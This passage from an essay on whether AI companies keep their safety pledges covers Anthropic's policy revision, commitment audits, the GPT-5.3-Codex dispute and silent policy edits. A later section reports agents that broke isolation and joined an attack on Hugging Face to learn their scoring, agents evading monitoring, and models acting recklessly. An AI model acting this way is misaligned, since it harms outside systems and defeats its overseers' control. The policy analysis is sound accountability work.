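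The February change is some evidence that Anthropic was not committed to pausing whatever the downsides, because it revised the rule once it expected them to be large. The change is weaker evidence if the rule was never that firm. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the policy's text had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not match them. He concedes that people could easily think the company had bound itself.

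Anthropic (2026) defends the change partly by pointing to what the old policy achieved. The company had introduced its stricter safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Other hopes for the policy were not met. Tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act, and the US federal government had made little progress on AI safety. Some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet alone. Anthropic could have redefined them to make compliance easy, but it argued that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

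The timing supports part of this defence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks after Anthropic's, as one would expect if safety practices are complements. But a developer gives up much less by publishing a framework than by delaying a model, so their frameworks are weak evidence that they would have paused if Anthropic had.

Critics say Anthropic dropped a promise just as it was about to matter. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic let people believe the pause commitment was binding and did not correct them. They worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. They also argue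 that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think an honest statement of its limits is better than a promise it would not keep. The old rule had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including unreleased models that pose significant extra risks.

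The reports could help rivals and the public judge Anthropic's conduct, although the company still does most of the judging itself. The strongest test of whether it is the committed type would come if it had a clear lead with a highly capable model but could not yet show that the model was safe. It has promised to delay in that case, even though it could lose much of its lead and perhaps a great deal of revenue.

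## Whether breaches are seen, agreed on and punished

If Anthropic is a strategic company, it will keep its promise to delay only if breaking the promise would hurt it more than delaying would. Breaking it would hurt that much only if outsiders noticed the breach, agreed that it was one, and treated Anthropic differently afterwards.

Li and Lukyanov's model assumes that breaches are seen, agreed on and punished, but its clearing rate, ρ, can also represent failures at any of these steps. A breach that the next partner misses, excuses or ignores does the offender no more harm than one whose stigma clears before they see it. With b at 3 and 80% of players honest, full cooperation by the young is an equilibrium only if at least 75% of breaches are punished. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 73% are punished, slightly below that threshold.

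### What outsiders can see

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of whether companies kept the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched the 16 signers' own documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. A company got a point only if a public document showed it had done what the indicator required.

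OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was about 53%, though versions of the paper give figures from 52% to 54%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them got nothing. (One passage gives 23%, but the scores of individual companies fit the lower figure.)

These scores depend on what companies published as well as on what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may not disclose how it protects its weights because the details would help a thief, so a missing point is weak evidence of a breach. Some of the high scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because they made no models that produce either, so a point is weak evidence that a company changed anything to keep its word.

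The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 45%. Apple signed a year later. The average across all signatories was 69% for the first group, falling to 56% with the second and 53% with Apple. This drop is consistent with dilution of the pledge, but it can't show that the later signatures made anyone less careful, because Wang and colleagues scored each company only once. To test for that effect, they would need to know how well the first seven kept their promises before the others joined.

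The two groups also differed in other ways. Six of the first seven companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%. Some signers do little model development, so promises about protecting model weights don't fit them well. The first group also had slightly longer to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues think a more likely explanation for the gap is that its normal business practices were closer to the commitments.

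It is easier to check whether a company has published a document it promised. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. Just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the 16 original signers had publicly failed to fulfil some part of the promise. It gave six of them an F and none more than a B−. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with published frameworks and six signers that still had none.

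Two of those six, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), still had no framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index gave companies without frameworks some credit for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic. A signature could therefore help a company's score even when the promised document was more than a year late.

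Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the index, using 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's overall grade was unchanged from the previous edition, published before the retreat, and its framework still got the highest grade of the nine. Because the overall grade covers so many things, someone who reads only that grade can miss a broken or abandoned promise.

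The Future of Life Institute relied mostly on public information and could not verify what companies told it. Its judgements also reflect a point of view, since it has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and several reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights, whose customers can add their own safety controls. These objections matter more for the grades than for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new documents.

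Promises about what happens inside a company are harder to check. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives an example from the Midas Project's work. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to run new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further tests and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

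A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, and that users therefore had it for seven days while Google pointed to the old model's evaluations. The test scores and timing make this plausible, but the public could not confirm it. Users could see the jump in performance immediately, but only Google could see the further tests.

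### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

People who agree on what a company did may still disagree about whether it broke a promise, because they disagree about what it had promised. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI's safety report for the model, describes it as the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported that, to prevent misuse, the company added safety training, automated monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced capabilities.

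Within a week, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. The group argued that the "High" label required a different set of safeguards, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. It also accused the company of breaking a California law, SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

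*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods). Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on indirect tests.

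Critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had read the documents, wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and another critic, Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

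OpenAI kept its promise only if it was right about both the rule and the model. Someone who thought it 70% likely to be right on each, independently, would put the chance that it kept its promise at 49%. Two fair-minded observers could easily disagree about whether it did, and one would then treat OpenAI as marked by a breach while the other treated its record as clear.

The timing counts against OpenAI, which published its reading of the rule in the system card on the day it released the model. If it had openly amended the framework beforehand, critics could have objected to the new rule but not accused it of a breach. In OpenAI's favour, it stated its reading openly, and it had applied the "High" label as a precaution, without proof that the model warranted it. If a company that does this faces accusations it could have avoided by waiting for proof, the next company will have a reason to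 wait.

No official body has publicly settled the question. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a release. Disagreement is common even when no company's interests are at stake. The two researchers who scored the White House commitments initially disagreed on 24% of their yes-or-no answers, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had answered at random. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording.

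A rule with a numerical limit leaves less room for argument. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, Gallagher reports. The score was not in dispute, so xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. An outsider can assess that defence much more easily than OpenAI's claim about autonomy.

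Gallagher argues that independent audits would not be enough, because companies write the rules they would be audited against. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. By Gallagher's account, this document is thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its levels of risk. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. Gallagher would prefer an independent body to write the standards, as happens in accounting. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued against detailed legal standards because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to choose good ones. An expert body could update its rules faster than a legislature, which partly answers this objection, but someone would still have to choose its members.

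### Open revisions and silent edits

A company that expects to break a promise can change the promise first. Anthropic did this openly in February 2026. It gave the new policy a version number and explained the change, so critics could compare the old and new texts and debate the differences. A public version history lets anyone judge a company's actions by the rules that applied at the time.

Breaches are much harder to see when a firm silently edits its policy. In January 2024 The Intercept noticed that OpenAI had removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses while rewriting its usage policies. OpenAI said the rewrite made the policies clearer, and the new text still prohibited using its tools to develop weapons. But the new page did not show that a broader ban had existed, so readers had to find a copy someone else had saved to see the old wording.

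A company can remove a pledge from its website without withdrawing it. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had taken its White House commitments off its website, a change that the Midas Project had spotted. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them. The government's own announcement was removed from the White House website when the administration changed, and is now in an archive of the Biden administration's pages. Wang and colleagues note that companies often retire documents or bury them several layers deep, which makes it hard to tell what is still in force.

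The harm a silent edit does depends on when the company makes it. An edit made before the company acts against a promise leaves people relying on a promise that no longer exists, while an edit made afterwards hides a breach. Outside archives make these edits detectable, and the Midas Project tracks changes to the leading companies' policies. But a customer would have to know about the tracker and check it, so a silent edit can still make a breach less likely to have consequences.

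California's law gives companies a reason to revise a promise before they break it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low standard. A company can write its own plan and revise it whenever necessary, as long as it follows the current version and tells the truth about it. This encourages honesty but doesn't stop companies from weakening their promises. The four leading developers that weakened their pause pledges did not have to break them first, so a record that listed only breaches would omit the largest change in what these companies have promised.

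### What followed the intrusions of 2026

The intrusions of July to September 2026 are the best test so far of what happens when something goes visibly wrong. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, people first argued, again, about the Preparedness Framework. Its "Critical" level, above "High", requires certain safeguards before development can continue. Calvin and Johnston both thought the models had reached that level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). If they were right, OpenAI could have broken its framework by continuing to develop the models without those safeguards, whether or not the attack itself broke any promise.

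METR, an outside research group, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation scored them. METR and another research group then spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its agents. They reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that agents could avoid the monitoring in several ways, and that OpenAI was not monitoring any reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

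Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real, but had not tried to hide what they did. Meta and Google also confirmed incidents, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. Within about ten weeks, the public had therefore learned of intrusions involving four leading developers, often with the developer's help.

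Formal consequences came later and fell on fewer companies. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The court has not yet tested these allegations. If the state wins, careless tests could become much more expensive for every developer, including those that made no commitments.

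Two days later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers complained that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and also cited its February decision to stop promising a pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the signers included prominent scientists, and the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. In this case an open revision damaged a company's reputation much as a breach might have. That should worry companies considering openly weakening a promise, but it also makes it more tempting to edit the promise silently.

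Nobody appears to have measured whether the companies lost customers, recruits or investors over any of this. Such a study would be difficult because four of the leading developers had incidents at about the same time, which leaves few similar companies for comparison, and all four were also releasing new products. Google and Meta are publicly traded, but most of their revenue comes from advertising, so even a serious loss of trust in their AI models might barely move their share prices. Figures on cancelled contracts or rejected job offers would be more useful, but the companies hold them.

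There is no clear sign that rivals punished one another either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all signed the White House accord on 29 September, after their models had entered outside systems. An honest company that refused to cooperate with any developer involved in such an incident would have been left with only xAI and Nvidia among the signers. Refusing might have been the wrong response, since an incident is not necessarily a breach and the accord was partly an attempt to prevent more incidents. Because several signers had incidents, and these may not have been breaches, they are weak evidence of whether developers would shut out a rival that was the only one to break its word.

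The pauses and new monitoring that followed the attack did burden OpenAI, but OpenAI imposed them on itself. It may have done so to prevent another attack, to avoid losing customers or to stay ahead of regulators. Only the last two reasons would show that reputation or the threat of punishment was working, and outsiders can't tell which reasons applied.

The legal penalty for breaking a safety framework is too small to explain much of a company's compliance. Gallagher gives the maximum under SB 53 as $1 million per violation and reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching a rate of $20 billion a year. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. An official finding of a violation could still hurt the company in other ways, such as by helping people who sue it or worrying its business customers.

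There are slight signs that companies care about how outsiders rate them. Five of the nine companies in the latest index answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios there had been little or no interest at first. He also said the survey was affecting discussions inside companies, but his institute runs the survey. Answering a survey also takes far less effort than delaying a model.

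### Climate targets that companies missed or dropped

Corporate climate targets offer better data on what happens after a broken promise, because hundreds of them came due in the same year. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) studied 1,041 firms that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, using the firms' own reports to CDP, which collects environmental data from companies. It counted a target as disappeared if the firm stopped reporting on it before giving a final result.

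| Outcome of the 2020 target | Firms | Firms that issued a press release about the outcome | Firms whose outcome reached the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 0 | 0 |

Jiang and colleagues used firms' reported emissions to calculate the results for some of the targets that disappeared, and found that 63% of those would have been missed, though some firms may have dropped a target to adopt a more ambitious one. If the same proportion held for all 320 targets that disappeared, about 290 firms, or 28% of the total, missed their targets, rather than the reported 8%. The news covered only three of these firms.

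The researchers then compared firms that missed their targets with firms that met them, to see whether missing a target had consequences. They found no significant difference in share prices around the time the results came out, and no significant overall effect on the tone of news coverage, ratings of environmental performance or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. The results were similar when they excluded firms in the industries that the pandemic had disrupted most. The one exception was that firms that missed unambitious targets got lower scores from one rating agency.

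Announcing a target, however, had brought firms more favourable news coverage and higher environmental ratings. A strategic firm could therefore gain by making a promise and lose nothing noticeable by breaking it. Jiang and colleagues also found that firms that set targets later tended to have worse environmental records. They suggest that these firms had noticed how little happened to those that failed. The explanation is reasonable, but the later firms may simply have been different from the start. The same problem affects the comparison between early and late signers of the White House commitments.

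The three misses that reached the news were by FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, which had all admitted the failure in their own reports. After headlines about the failures, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected over about two weeks, and FedEx's did 4.2% worse. Both firms also faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are too few to show that the articles caused the weaker returns, but they fit the researchers' worry that the public punishes firms that admit a failure more than firms that conceal one. The same could happen to AI developers that report their own incidents.

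AI developers are few and journalists follow them closely, so a visible failure is much more likely to reach the news than one at these firms. But many AI safety promises depend on judgements about what a model can do, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows. An emissions target is a number with a date, so there is little to argue about once somebody looks up the result. More publicity might be enough to make climate targets effective, but AI companies would also need clearer promises and someone to rule on whether they have been broken.

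Share prices may also be a poor guide to whether a company's promises are working. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 2,417 announcements of climate targets and found that share prices tended to fall after them. Prices fell further when the firm's disclosures were more credible, and the firms whose shares fell furthest went on to cut their emissions more. Investors seem to have recognized which firms were serious about their targets and expected the cuts to cost those firms money. If investors in AI companies think the same way, a believable promise to delay a model could lower a company's share price, and news that the company had dropped the promise could raise it.
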